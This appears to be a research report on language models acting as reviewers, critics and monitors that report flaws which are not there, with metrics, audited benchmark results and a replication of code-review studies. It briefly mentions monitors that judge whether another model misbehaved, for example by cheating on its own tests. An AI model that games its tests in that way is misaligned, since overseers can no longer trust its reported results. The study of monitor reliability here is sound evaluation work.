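# When language models acting as reviewers, critics or monitors report flaws that are not there

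## What a false finding is and how it is counted

In this report, a reviewer is any large language model asked to judge a piece of work, such as a program, a proof, a scientific paper or the log of another model's actions. A finding is a reviewer's claim that the work contains a particular flaw. A finding is false if the work does not contain that flaw.

Suppose a task asks for the largest number in a non-empty list, and a programmer submits this function:

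```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers[1:]:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

A model told to review a function that finds the largest number in a list replies that the loop skips the first element, so the function returns the wrong answer whenever the largest number comes first. The reply is specific and confident but wrong, because the function stores the first element in `best` before the loop starts. Given the list [9, 2, 4], the function correctly returns 9.

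### What reviewers return

Reviewers work in four main roles, and the form of their output limits what anyone can count afterwards.

A code reviewer reads a program, usually with a description of what it should do. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave models hardware modules written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and required a verdict of correct, buggy or abstain, with a confidence and a short reason. Other code reviewers return a list of findings. One prompt in *PROBE* (2026), a study of coding agents that search whole repositories for bugs, requires an array in which each finding has a severity, a confidence, line numbers, a description and, if the agent knows one, a fix. The prompt also includes the sentence "An empty array is a valid result."

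A critic reads a question and an answer and comments on what is wrong with the answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's CriticGPT, which quoted passages from an answer and attached a comment to each.

A grader returns a mark, which may be a number, a pass or fail, or a label from a fixed list. Mahmud also had two models grade the reviewers' explanations by labelling each one grounded, spurious or vague.

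A monitor reads what another model did and judges whether that model misbehaved, for instance by cheating on its own tests. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tried two output formats. The monitor either gave only a yes-or-no judgement or also had to quote its evidence whenever it reported misbehaviour.

A reviewer's verdict can be right even when the finding behind it is false. In one of Mahmud's cases, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module whose reset was wrong, but they blamed legal syntax and never mentioned the reset. Of 1,309 correct rejections across twelve models, the graders labelled 50 as resting on a false technical claim, and a human check confirmed 48 of those. False findings therefore also occur in reviews of flawed work, and a test that scores only verdicts will miss them.

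### Four kinds of doubtful finding

The claim about the skipped element describes a flaw that does not exist. Real cases can be harder to recognize. Mahmud reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected a correct module with a stated confidence of 0.98, claiming that a shift operation would cut a result to four bits. Under Verilog's rules, the result keeps all eight bits.

A reviewer might instead object that `best` is a vague name for a variable. This finding is true but trivial, and rejecting the function because of it would be a mistake, since the function still works. Some measurements count trivial complaints together with invented ones. McAleese and colleagues had human raters score whether a critique contained "any hallucinated bugs or any nitpicks", so the resulting figure is not a rate of false findings alone.

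A reviewer might report that a function fails its task because it crashes on an empty list. If the task promised a non-empty list, the crash is real but breaks no requirement, so the report is a false finding. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, call this an added requirement. They sorted the reasons that five models gave for 4,190 rejections of programs labelled correct, and 14.1% of the reasons were added requirements. In the largest group, at 48.2%, the models claimed that the algorithm was wrong, often without naming an input on which it would fail. Complaints about speed, style or rounding made up a small fraction.

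Added requirements are not always easy to identify. A working programmer might expect a function to handle an empty list even if nobody wrote that down. Whether a complaint about the missing case counts as false depends on what the task states. If a test set's task descriptions lack detail, people will disagree about such complaints, and careful scoring can't settle the disagreement.

If `best` instead starts at 0 and the loop runs over the whole list, the function wrongly returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. If the tests use only positive numbers, the function still passes and is labeled "correct". A reviewer that points out the problem with negative numbers is right, but its report is counted as a false finding.

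A count of false findings is only as reliable as the label audit behind it, meaning the check that items marked clean or flawed really are so. Jin and Chen assumed that programs labelled correct were correct, though they acknowledge this may fail in places, so their list of rejection reasons has no entry for a reviewer that was right. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated their study with newer models and then examined the supposedly correct programs that at least one model had rejected. It confirmed defects in 39 programs not previously known to be faulty, and for 29 of them a model that rejected the program had named the defect. Mahmud found that one module labelled correct, which all twelve models rejected, conflicted with its own specification.

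Some findings remain undecided even after careful checking. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), which tested models that review scientific papers, therefore classified each finding as a confirmed issue, a false positive or ambiguous.

### The three error rates

A clean item is a piece of work that independent evidence shows to be free of the kind of flaw the reviewer is looking for. In an invented example, a reviewer sees 100 programs one at a time. Tests and inspection have already established that 80 are clean and 20 are flawed.

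| | Reviewer passes it | Reviewer flags it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean program | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Flawed program | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The **false-alarm rate** is the share of clean items that the reviewer flags or rejects. Here it is 12/80, or 15%.

The **miss rate** is the share of flawed items that the reviewer passes. Here it is 2/20, or 10%.

The **false share of findings** is the fraction of reported findings that are false. If each of the 30 flagged programs gets one finding, and every finding on a flawed program names its real flaw, then only the 12 findings on programs without flaws are false, and the false share is 12/30, or 40%.

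The first and last of these figures are based on the same twelve mistakes, but they matter to different people. Someone who submits a clean program has a 15% chance of having it wrongly rejected. An engineer who reads the reviewer's reports finds that two in five are baseless. The rates differ because clean programs outnumber flawed ones four to one, and the gap widens as the base rate (the share of flawed items among all items reviewed) falls.

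The two assumptions behind the 40% often fail. Suppose three of the eighteen findings on flawed programs misidentified the flaw. The false share would rise to 15/30, or 50%, while the false-alarm rate and the miss rate stayed the same. A reviewer that returns lists may also attach five findings to a single program, some true and some false. Labels marking which programs are flawed are enough to compute the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, but computing the false share requires someone to check each finding.

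Many studies use the terms precision and recall. Precision is the share of findings that are real, or one minus the false share, and recall is the share of real flaws that are found, or one minus the miss rate.

### The same rates under other names

Published figures have to be converted to a common convention before they can be compared, partly because authors disagree about which outcome to call "positive". Jin and Chen treat a correct program as the positive case, so they count a rejected correct program as a false negative and an accepted buggy program as a false positive. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, they asked GPT-4o for a verdict and an explanation and recorded a false-positive rate of 0.00% and a false-negative rate of 58.5%. The model therefore rejected more than half of the programs labelled correct, but a reader used to the opposite convention would take the 0.00%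 to mean that it never raised a false alarm.

The abbreviation FAR is even more confusing because it has two meanings. Mahmud uses it for the false acceptance rate, the share of buggy modules that a reviewer lets through, while Yang and colleagues use it for the false alarm rate, the share of benign transcripts that a monitor flags. A FAR of 2% therefore means few missed bugs in Mahmud's benchmark but few false accusations in Yang's.

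| Work | Name for the false-alarm rate | Name for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen | false-negative rate (FNR) | false-positive rate (FPR) |
| Farrag | false rejection | false acceptance |
| Mahmud | false rejection rate (FRR) | false acceptance rate (FAR) |
| Yang and colleagues | false alarm rate (FAR) | miss rate (MR) |

Zubeldia and colleagues report a "false-positive rate" that does not fit in the table because it has a different denominator. They divide the number of clearly false findings by all the findings a reviewer raised on papers with no planted error. Ambiguous findings count in the denominator but not in the numerator, so the actual share of false findings on those papers may be somewhat higher.

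Measuring false findings as a share of all findings can lead to the opposite conclusion from counting them per paper. With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 131 findings on 15 machine-learning papers, of which 12 (about 9%) were false. With a long structured prompt, it raised 69, of which 9 (about 13%) were false. The number of false findings per paper fell from 0.8 to 0.6, but their share rose because the longer prompt roughly halved the number of general comments, which were seldom wrong.

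### Why a test needs clean items

A reviewer that flags all 100 programs above catches the 20 flawed ones, for a miss rate of zero, but also rejects the 80 clean ones. A test with only the flawed programs would show the zero miss rate but not the false rejections, so it could not distinguish this reviewer from a careful one.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) concludes that recall can now be measured but precision cannot. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and counted how many each system caught. GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort caught the most, 71, and reported 512 findings in total. The same model without reasoning caught 66 and reported 704 findings. Nobody checked the hundreds of other findings, and some may well be right, since the original papers had problems of their own.

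A score that counts only the real flaws caught also favours reviewers that report many issues. In Litvak's results, the more successful systems tended to report more issues overall. McAleese and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. A developer who chose a reviewer by its catch rate alone could end up with the one that reports the most issues.

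Clean items are harder to obtain than flawed ones. Planting an error takes one edit, but showing that a work has no errors requires examining all of it. A published paper without a planted error may still contain its authors' own mistakes, so Zubeldia and colleagues checked each finding on their unaltered copies. For programs, tests can provide evidence of correctness, but only for the behavior they cover.

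Several benchmarks use matched pairs, in which the reviewer sees a clean and a flawed version of the same item separately. Yang and colleagues built 1,505 such pairs for monitors. Because both versions answer the same request, a reviewer cannot score well just by flagging certain subjects or harder tasks. Mahmud also reports the share of pairs in which a reviewer judged both versions correctly. That share would be zero for a reviewer that flags everything, even though half of its individual verdicts would be right.

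Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, offers another single figure, from an experiment on chains of six agents that could each raise an alarm about a fault. It is the share of defective cases that set off an alarm minus the share of clean cases that do:

*J* = P(alarm | defective) − P(alarm | clean)

For the invented reviewer above, *J* is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. For one that flags everything it is 1 − 1 = 0.

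With clean items, researchers can also test whether the wording of a request contributes to false findings. A request to find bugs, criticise an answer or watch for violations implies that there is something to find, and a model following such a request may report a flaw that isn't there. If so, the same model should report fewer flaws in the same clean items when the request leaves open whether any exist.

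The role does not always have this effect. Arslan also had a separate model act as auditor, reading the six agents' reports and naming the step where a fault had entered. In 7,996 clean cases where no agent had raised an alarm, the auditor accused nobody. In clean cases where an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party 34.4% of the time when one model played the agents and 62.6% when another did. In that experiment, the false accusations came from suspicion already in the reports, not from the auditor role alone.

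## Testing code reviewers on correct programs

Short programming exercises are convenient for measuring false alarms because each comes with a written requirement, a reference solution and some tests. A researcher can give a model a program that should be correct and see whether the model accepts it. Jin and Chen, of the University of Sydney, did this with several models and three versions of the prompt. In November 2026 Farrag, of the University of East London, repeated their experiment on newer models and also checked whether the programs labelled correct really were. Settling the disputed labels changed the measured false-alarm rate more than changing the prompt did.

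### Matched pairs and three prompts

In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) tested three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on correct programs only, so a model that approved everything would have earned a perfect score. For the 2026 study, they added a buggy version of every program and tested five models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B.

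The matched pairs came from three public benchmarks. HumanEval has 164 short Python tasks, and a companion dataset supplies a buggy version of each reference solution. MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) has only correct solutions, so Jin and Chen took the opening of a buggy solution from another collection and joined it to the rest of the correct one. This gave 533 pairs. QuixBugs has 40 algorithms, each with a known defect and a corrected version.

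Each model judged each program under three prompts. With the verdict-only prompt, it answered yes or no to whether the code meets the requirement. With the explanation prompt, it also had to give a short reason after the verdict. With the explain-and-fix prompt, it had to give a verdict, then explain any "no" by referring to particular lines, conditions or behaviours, then provide corrected code. The explain-and-fix prompt also included an instruction to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints, and this instruction mattered for the labels.

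All three formats ask for the verdict first, so a model like GPT-4o, which does no hidden reasoning before it replies, gives its verdict before it writes any explanation. If it rejects more programs under the longer prompts, the wording of the request must be the cause, because the explanation comes too late to affect the verdict.

### How far the verdicts moved

GPT-4o changed the most. On HumanEval, it rejected 43 of the 164 programs labelled correct under the verdict-only prompt and 120 under the explain-and-fix prompt. The number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 4 to 0.

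These are the false-alarm rates of all five models on HumanEval:

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

Farrag later averaged the results over the five models and three benchmarks. The mean false-alarm rate was 41.9% with the verdict-only prompt and 60.7% with the explain-and-fix prompt, while the miss rate fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. The false-alarm rate rose in all fifteen combinations of model and benchmark. The increases ranged from 3.8 points for Claude to 52.0 points for GPT-4o, both on MBPP. Without GPT-4o, the mean increase would be about 13 points instead of 19.

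Asking only for an explanation had no consistent effect. Mistral rejected fewer correct programs on all three benchmarks when it had to give a reason, and Gemini rejected fewer on two of them. Asking for both an explanation and a fix increased false alarms in every case.

The direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact rates. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of correct HumanEval programs with the verdict-only prompt and 89.0% with the explain-and-fix prompt, both roughly twenty points above the 2026 figures for a model of the same name. Rates also differ within the 2026 study, where Claude's explain-and-fix rate on HumanEval is 36.0% in the main results and 46.0% as the baseline for another experiment.

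Longer prompts don't always lead to more rejections. In 2025, Jin and Chen also tried two prompts that didn't ask for a fix. One had the model list the obligations in the requirement and check the code against each, and the other had it describe the required and actual behaviour separately before comparing them. GPT-4o's false-alarm rate on HumanEval fell from 47.6% with the verdict-only prompt to 28.0% with the list of obligations and 14.6% with the comparison, but on MBPP the list of obligations raised the rate from 36.3% to 51.7%. Because this version of the study included no buggy programs, its results can't show whether the comparison made GPT-4o more accurate or just more lenient.

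In an earlier experiment, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight older models judge Java and Python functions, with and without a request for a rationale. They measured agreement between verdicts and test results with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For GPT-4-turbo, the best of the eight, kappa was 0.17 with a rationale and 0.16 without on Java, and 0.07 and 0.05 on Python. These small differences do not necessarily contradict the effect, because kappa combines missed bugs and false alarms. If a prompt reduces missed bugs but increases false alarms, kappa may barely change, which is a good reason to report the two rates separately.

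### What the models objected to

The 4,190 rejection reasons that Jin and Chen sorted fall into twelve categories, and four of these account for 87.2% of the total. To see how they differ, take an invented requirement: given a list of exam scores and a pass mark, return how many scores reach the pass mark. This function meets it:

```python
def count_passes(scores, pass_mark):
    count = 0
    for s in scores:
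        if s >= pass_mark:
            count += 1
    return count
```

The objections in this table are also invented, one for each category.

| Category | Share of rejections | Example of an objection | Why the objection is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | The algorithm does not count the scores properly. | No list of scores produces a wrong count. |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | The function must refuse scores above 100. | The requirement sets no maximum. |
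| Boundary error | 13.2% | The function leaves out a score equal to the pass mark. | The `>=` comparison includes it. |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | The function should return the passing scores themselves. | The requirement asks how many there are. |

The most common objection, a broad claim that the logic is wrong with no failing input, is also the most tedious to refute, because the developer has to verify the whole function again. A developer can check a boundary claim by running one input, and a claim based on an added or misread requirement by rereading a sentence. The same four categories were the most common for every model, and the number of broad logic claims ranged from 220 for Gemini to 527 for Llama.

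Some reviewers rejected programs but described no fault in their explanations. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to check whether each explanation matched its verdict, without judging the code. It found 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's own reviews, and in 93% of these the verdict was "no" while the explanation described a program that meets its requirement. Most of Gemini's 147 contradictions were a "yes" followed by a description of faults. Software that reads only the verdict would miss all of these contradictions.

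### Auditing the labels before the test

A basic label audit takes little work. Before Crupi and colleagues used CoderEval, a benchmark of 460 Java and Python problems, they ran every reference solution against its own tests, and 59 failed. They then submitted functions that had an empty body or only returned a fixed value such as `null` or 0. For 27 problems, one of these functions passed the tests. They dropped all 86 problems, nearly a fifth of the benchmark.

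Farrag did a more thorough audit of the files that Jin and Chen had released, and the first thing to come out was that the MBPP tests had never run. Each test had this form (the content here is invented):

```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([9, 2, 4]) == 9
```

The assertion in this definition runs only when another line calls `check` with the function under test, and the released code contained no such call. The verification step therefore passed any MBPP program that loaded, which meant all 533 programs labelled correct and 252 of those labelled buggy. When Farrag added the missing calls, 507 of the "correct" programs passed and none of the buggy ones did. The original labels came from the benchmarks, so the missing calls did not create the wrong labels, but they disabled the check that should have exposed them.

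Tests that run can still be too weak to catch bugs. On HumanEval, 12 of the 164 buggy programs passed the released tests, and on QuixBugs 35 of the 40 did. A researcher who runs the tests only on the correct program in each pair would not notice this, because correct programs pass weak tests too.

The next problem was that the 533 MBPP pairs cover just 91 requirements, each with one reference solution, so each solution appears about six times on average. If a model wrongly rejects a correct solution, the mistake may count six times. If the solution is defective and the model rightly rejects it, that may also count as six false alarms. Eight defective MBPP solutions accounted for 46 of the 533 pairs. The repetition also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the sample contains only 91 separate reference solutions.

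Farrag then ran each distinct program against the strongest public tests available. For HumanEval, these were the HumanEval+ tests, which add many more inputs to the originals. The equivalent tests for MBPP were usable for only 31 of the 91 tasks, so Farrag used the benchmark's own three assertions for the other 60. Seventeen HumanEval reference solutions, about one in ten, and the eight from MBPP failed the stronger tests.

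The labels on the buggy programs also had faults. Of 528 distinct MBPP programs labeled buggy, 277 did not compile, mostly because of broken indentation, which the prompts told reviewers to ignore. For 28 of these programs, restoring the indentation produced a reference solution with no known defect, so a reviewer that followed its instructions and accepted the program was marked as having missed a bug.

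Farrag removed programs that did not compile, that the tests could not assess, or whose labels conflicted with the tests, and then added Java translations of the HumanEval tasks. The audited set held 1,036 programs, 424 labelled correct and 612 labelled buggy. A trial run on 5% of the tasks before the main experiment revealed three more defective reference solutions and several faults in the experiment's own code.

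### Six newer models on the audited programs

The new reviewers, named in the table below, were six models from six companies. Each judged every audited program under Jin and Chen's three prompts, in random order. Farrag decided beforehand that an increase of five percentage points in false alarms would justify choosing a different prompt.

| Reviewer | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
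|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.8% | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.3% | 13.9% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 10.1% | 14.6% | 18.4% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 7.6% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1.9% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.8% | 16.3% | 18.6% |
| All six | 10.6% | 14.0% | 16.0% |

The overall false-alarm rate rose from 10.6% to 16.0% under the longer prompt. When each reviewer was compared with itself on the same programs, the increase was 5.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.0 to 6.7. The interval includes five points, the size chosen in advance, so it is unclear whether the true increase is that large. Among 2,537 pairs of verdicts on correct programs, 158 changed from acceptance to rejection and 22 changed from rejection to acceptance.

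With the longer prompt, the miss rate only fell from 1.0% to 0.8%, because these reviewers already caught almost every planted bug when they returned only a verdict.

The reviewer made a bigger difference than the prompt. With the verdict-only prompt, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9% of the programs labelled correct and GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8%. Changing the prompt affected GPT-6 Luna least, apparently because it was already strict.

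Repeating a request sometimes changed the answer. Farrag had second answers for 167 rejections of correct programs, and in 28 of these cases, about one in six, the second answer was an acceptance. The prompt comparison used only one answer per program and prompt, so individual verdicts are somewhat noisy even where the averages are fairly stable.

A model acting as judge found that 99.5% of the explanations for correctly rejecting buggy programs identified the planted change. Jin and Chen had reported much lower figures, between 38% and 75%, but they measured whether the explanation matched the benchmark's category for the bug. In one of their examples, a loop that counts digits stops when the number reaches 12. The reviewer identified that condition and described the wrong results it caused, but Jin and Chen scored the explanation as a mismatch because it called the fault missing logic,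 while the benchmark classed it as a wrong value. This difference in scoring may explain much of the gap between the two studies.

#### Stronger models from the same families

Farrag also tested two larger models from the same families as the original reviewers. Under the explain-and-fix prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the programs labelled correct, compared with 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected 9.4%, compared with 18.4% for Qwen 3.8 Flash. The prompt also had less effect on the larger models. Asking for an explanation and a fix raised the false alarm rate by 1.9 percentage points for Opus and 7.8 for Haiku, and by 2.1 for Plus and 8.3 for Flash. The interval for the Plus increase includes zero.

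Two pairs of models are weak evidence that stronger reviewers reject fewer correct programs, and another result in the study conflicts with it. A coding agent running GPT-6.2 Astra, with permission to execute code, rejected 26 of the 143 audited HumanEval programs labelled correct, or 18.2%. GPT-6 Luna, the smaller model from the same company, rejected 16.8% of them without tools. The agent differed from the other reviewers in more than its model, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of model strength.

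These rates are also hard to interpret because the audit missed quite a few real defects. A model that rejects fewer programs labelled correct may be making fewer mistakes, or it may be overlooking those defects.

### The "correct" programs that were still wrong

One MBPP task is to find the smallest natural number whose factorial is divisible by a given number. The benchmark's example gives 4 for an input of 5, but 4! is 24, which is not divisible by 5. The reference solution also returns 6 for an input of 7, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. The solution passed the audit because its tests never exposed the fault.

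To find such cases, Farrag looked for a valid input on which a program breaks its written requirement. Inputs generated for a later step, which compares a rejected program with the reviewer's proposed fix, exposed 36 defective programs. Farrag then went through all 135 programs labelled correct that at least one reviewer had rejected under the explain-and-fix prompt, running counterexamples taken from the reviews and from the requirements. By the end of that check, 77 of the 135 had a confirmed defect. In another 29 the requirement was ambiguous, and in only 23 did the search find nothing wrong. (The remaining six kept an earlier classification.)

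Including a few found in other ways, 79 of the 424 audited "correct" programs were defective, or nearly one in five. The search through rejected programs added 39 of these, and the reviewers had already identified the fault in 29 of those 39 when they objected.

Most of those 39 were Java translations. Translating a correct Python program into Java line by line can introduce a bug that tests with small positive numbers never trigger. Python integers can grow without limit, but Java's standard integer wraps around to negative numbers past 2,147,483,647. The two languages also handle remainders of negative numbers differently, so −7 % 3 is 2 in Python and −1 in Java.

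After the defective programs were removed and some wrongly excluded ones restored, the false-alarm rate was 3.7% for the verdict-only prompt and 5.9% for the explain-and-fix prompt. The paired increase was 2.2 points (interval 1.1 to 3.2), below the five-point threshold. These figures exclude 29 programs that fail only at a numeric limit. That exclusion is debatable, because a reasonable developer might say that an exercise about adding small numbers doesn't require handling that limit. If those programs count as correct, the rates rise to 5.0% and 8.7%.

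Tests built on planted errors have the same weakness. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) matches each finding to a planted error by line number, shared keywords and type of error. It counts every unmatched finding as false, even if the finding correctly identifies a defect that predates the planted errors. A reviewer that reports such defects can therefore get a lower precision score.

### Why searching the rejected programs lowers the rate

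Farrag treats the 3.7% and 5.9% as a check on the main results, not a replacement for them, because the search for defects concentrated on programs that a reviewer had rejected. An invented example illustrates the resulting bias. Suppose a benchmark labels 100 programs correct, but 20 are defective. A reviewer rejects 10 of the defective programs and 6 of the clean ones. The true false-alarm rate is 6 out of 80, or 7.5%.

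A researcher who inspects only the rejected programs finds the 10 defective ones and removes them. That leaves 6 false alarms among the 90 programs still labelled "correct", a rate of 6.7%. This is much closer to the true rate than the uncorrected 16%, but it is slightly too low because the 90 programs include the other 10 defective ones, which the reviewer accepted. Removing those as well would give 6 false alarms among 80 programs, or 7.5%.

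Medical researchers encounter the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of ways to assess a test when no perfect reference exists, describes "discrepancy analysis", in which only patients whose results disagree with the reference receive a further test. According to the review, this method is generally not recommended because it gives biased estimates.

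In Farrag's data the bias is probably small. About 260 of the 424 programs labelled correct were not rejected in the sets that Farrag searched. Even if a fifth of those had hidden defects, the explain-and-fix rate would rise only from 5.9% to roughly 7%. Another uncertainty biases the rate in the opposite direction. The number of verdicts in the corrected analysis implies that most of the programs with ambiguous requirements still count as correct, so a reviewer's objection to the ambiguity still counts as a false alarm.

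A researcher can avoid most of the bias by searching a random sample of the accepted programs as thoroughly as the rejected ones. The accepted programs take more work to search because they come with no reported flaw to check.

### How the two studies compare

The published rates of 60.7% and 5.9% describe the same prompt on largely the same exercises, and several steps separate them.

| Reviewers and labels | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
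|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, disputed labels settled | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The prompt effect has the same direction at every step. On the audited programs, all six newer models rejected more correct code when they had to explain and fix it than when they gave only a verdict. The proportional increase is also similar. The explain-and-fix rate was 1.45 times the verdict-only rate in the original study and between 1.37 and 1.51 times in Farrag's replication, depending on the scoring. Farrag did not calculate intervals for these ratios, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

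The size of the effect did not replicate. With the original labels and scoring, the increase was 18.8 points for the old reviewers and 5.4 for the new ones. The ratio was similar, but the new reviewers started from a lower rate, so the increase meant far fewer extra rejections. A team choosing a prompt will care about how many rejections it gets.

Wrong labels can't explain the drop between the first two rows of the table, because both rows use the same labels. They also can't explain the high false-alarm rate in the original GPT-4o result, where the model rejected 120 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions under the explain-and-fix prompt. Even if GPT-4o rejected every defective solution, more than 76 of the 164 would have to be defective for its false-alarm rate to fall below half, and the stronger tests found 17.

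The most likely explanation for that first drop is that the newer models are better reviewers, but the comparison can't prove it because other conditions changed too. Jin and Chen set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero, while Farrag left it at each provider's default. The system prompt, the way the models were accessed and the date were different. The original paper and its code also give different identifiers for the Claude and Mistral models, so it is unclear which versions produced the old results.

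The third row also adds the Java programs and a stricter way of reading verdicts, but the audit's effect is easier to isolate. On the Python benchmarks alone, with verdicts read the same way before and after, the audit lowered the average false-alarm rate from about 14% to 9% for the verdict-only prompt and from about 20% to 14% for the explain-and-fix prompt. The original rates were probably too high for the same reason, but by an unknown amount. Rerunning the original models on the audited programs, with the original settings, would show how much of their 60.7% was real.

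## Testing critics and graders on sound papers, proofs and answers

Researchers who test reviewers on research papers and long proofs have no direct way to certify that an item has no flaws. They cannot run a paper on another input as they could a program, and a reader who finds no mistake in a long proof may have missed one.

Researchers usually plant errors in some copies of a paper and leave one copy unaltered, as a substitute for a paper known to be sound. The unaltered copy may still contain mistakes of its own, so someone has to judge whether each flaw reported in it is real. The judges are mostly other language models because experts' time is expensive. Using a panel of models from different companies makes it less likely that one model's blind spot decides the outcome, and the panel can mark findings it can't settle as "ambiguous".

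A criticism of an unaltered paper counts as false only if the judges decide it is. Most of these studies report the share of findings that are false instead of a false-alarm rate, and a lenient or careless judge changes every figure.

### Answers and solutions with a known verdict

Early evidence of false findings came from problems outside programming whose answers can be checked exactly. One is graph colouring, where the task is to colour a set of points so that no two points joined by a line share a colour. A short program can check any answer. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, had GPT-4 solve these puzzles and criticise its own answers. It rejected most of the correct colourings, sometimes by reporting a clash between two points that no line joined. The prompt listed every line,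 so the model had invented the flaw. After revising its answers in response to this criticism, GPT-4 had fewer correct colourings than at the start.

Worked solutions in mathematics can also have a settled verdict, if experts read them line by line. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,400 solutions that models wrote to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad questions. Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or certified that there was none. The models under test had to do the same, so any step they named in a fully correct solution was a false finding. These are the false-alarm rates of two OpenAI models on the correct solutions:

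| Source of the problems | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 8.8% | 2.1% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 23.4% | 4.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 41.6% | 4.4% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 34.4% | 8.3% |

GPT-4o raised far more false alarms on the harder problems, as we would expect if it objects to steps it can't follow. The smaller o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, wrongly faulted fewer than one in ten correct solutions even on the hardest set. Both models date from 2024. Today's models are much stronger at mathematics, so they probably raise even fewer false alarms on these problems.

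The solutions in *ProcessBench* are short and divided into numbered steps. A research proof leaves many steps for the reader to fill in, and a teacher marking homework must also decide how many marks to deduct for an unexplained step. A low false-alarm rate on numbered solutions is encouraging for checking proofs and marking homework, but it doesn't measure how often a model would raise false alarms in either task.

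### Thirty preprints with and without planted errors

It is harder to know whether a research paper is sound than whether a proof or an answer is correct. Zubeldia and colleagues took 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, all posted after the knowledge cut-offs of the models they used, and made four versions of each. One version was unaltered, and the other three each carried four planted errors: one in the citations, one in the numbers, one in the mathematics and one in the general argument or presentation. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant. For example, one paper reported a speed-up of about 200 times, from 13 hours to 4 minutes, and an altered copy gave 6 minutes instead of 4. The 30 papers received 357 planted errors in total.

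Twelve systems reviewed the papers. Six were single calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, with each model tested on two prompts, a one-sentence request for a referee report and nearly 6,000 words of instructions. Two used Claude Code, an agent that could run code and fetch other papers, with the same two prompts. Three were publicly available reviewers: the Stanford Agentic Reviewer (tested on astrophysics only) and two small models trained specifically for reviewing. The last was the team's own system, Skepthical, in which separate agents check equations with algebra software, arithmetic with code, and citations against the cited papers.

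GPT-4.1 picked out the clear claims from each review of an unaltered copy and sorted them into the same four types for checking. Two models with access to the cited papers judged the citation claims, and a third decided when they disagreed. Python code tested numerical claims, algebra software tested mathematical ones, and three models with access to the whole paper voted on the rest.

Most systems had a low false share. Skepthical's was 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. Every system except the two small trained models stayed below 9% in astrophysics. Those two had the highest false shares and also caught less than 3% of the planted errors, so a more thorough search does not explain their false findings.

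#### What the instructions changed

The team also tried a 471-word prompt that named the four kinds of error to look for and gave a brief example of each. The table gives the false share for all three prompts, first for astrophysics and then for machine learning.

| Reviewer | One sentence | 471-word checklist | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0% / 5.9% | 19.3% / 10.9% | 5.2% / 11.5% |
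| GPT-5.5 | 8.7% / 9.2% | 17.1% / 21.4% | 3.4% / 13.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.0% / 3.5% | 27.3% / 21.4% | 5.6% / 22.7% |
| Claude Code | 7.4% / 7.4% | 16.7% / 12.0% | 3.5% / 6.8% |

The full instructions had no consistent effect. In astrophysics, they lowered the false share for GPT-5.5 and Gemini but raised it for Claude Opus. In machine learning, they raised it for all three. Claude Code's false share fell in both fields, perhaps because the full instructions led it to write and run checking scripts. It never did this on the astrophysics papers with the one-sentence prompt.

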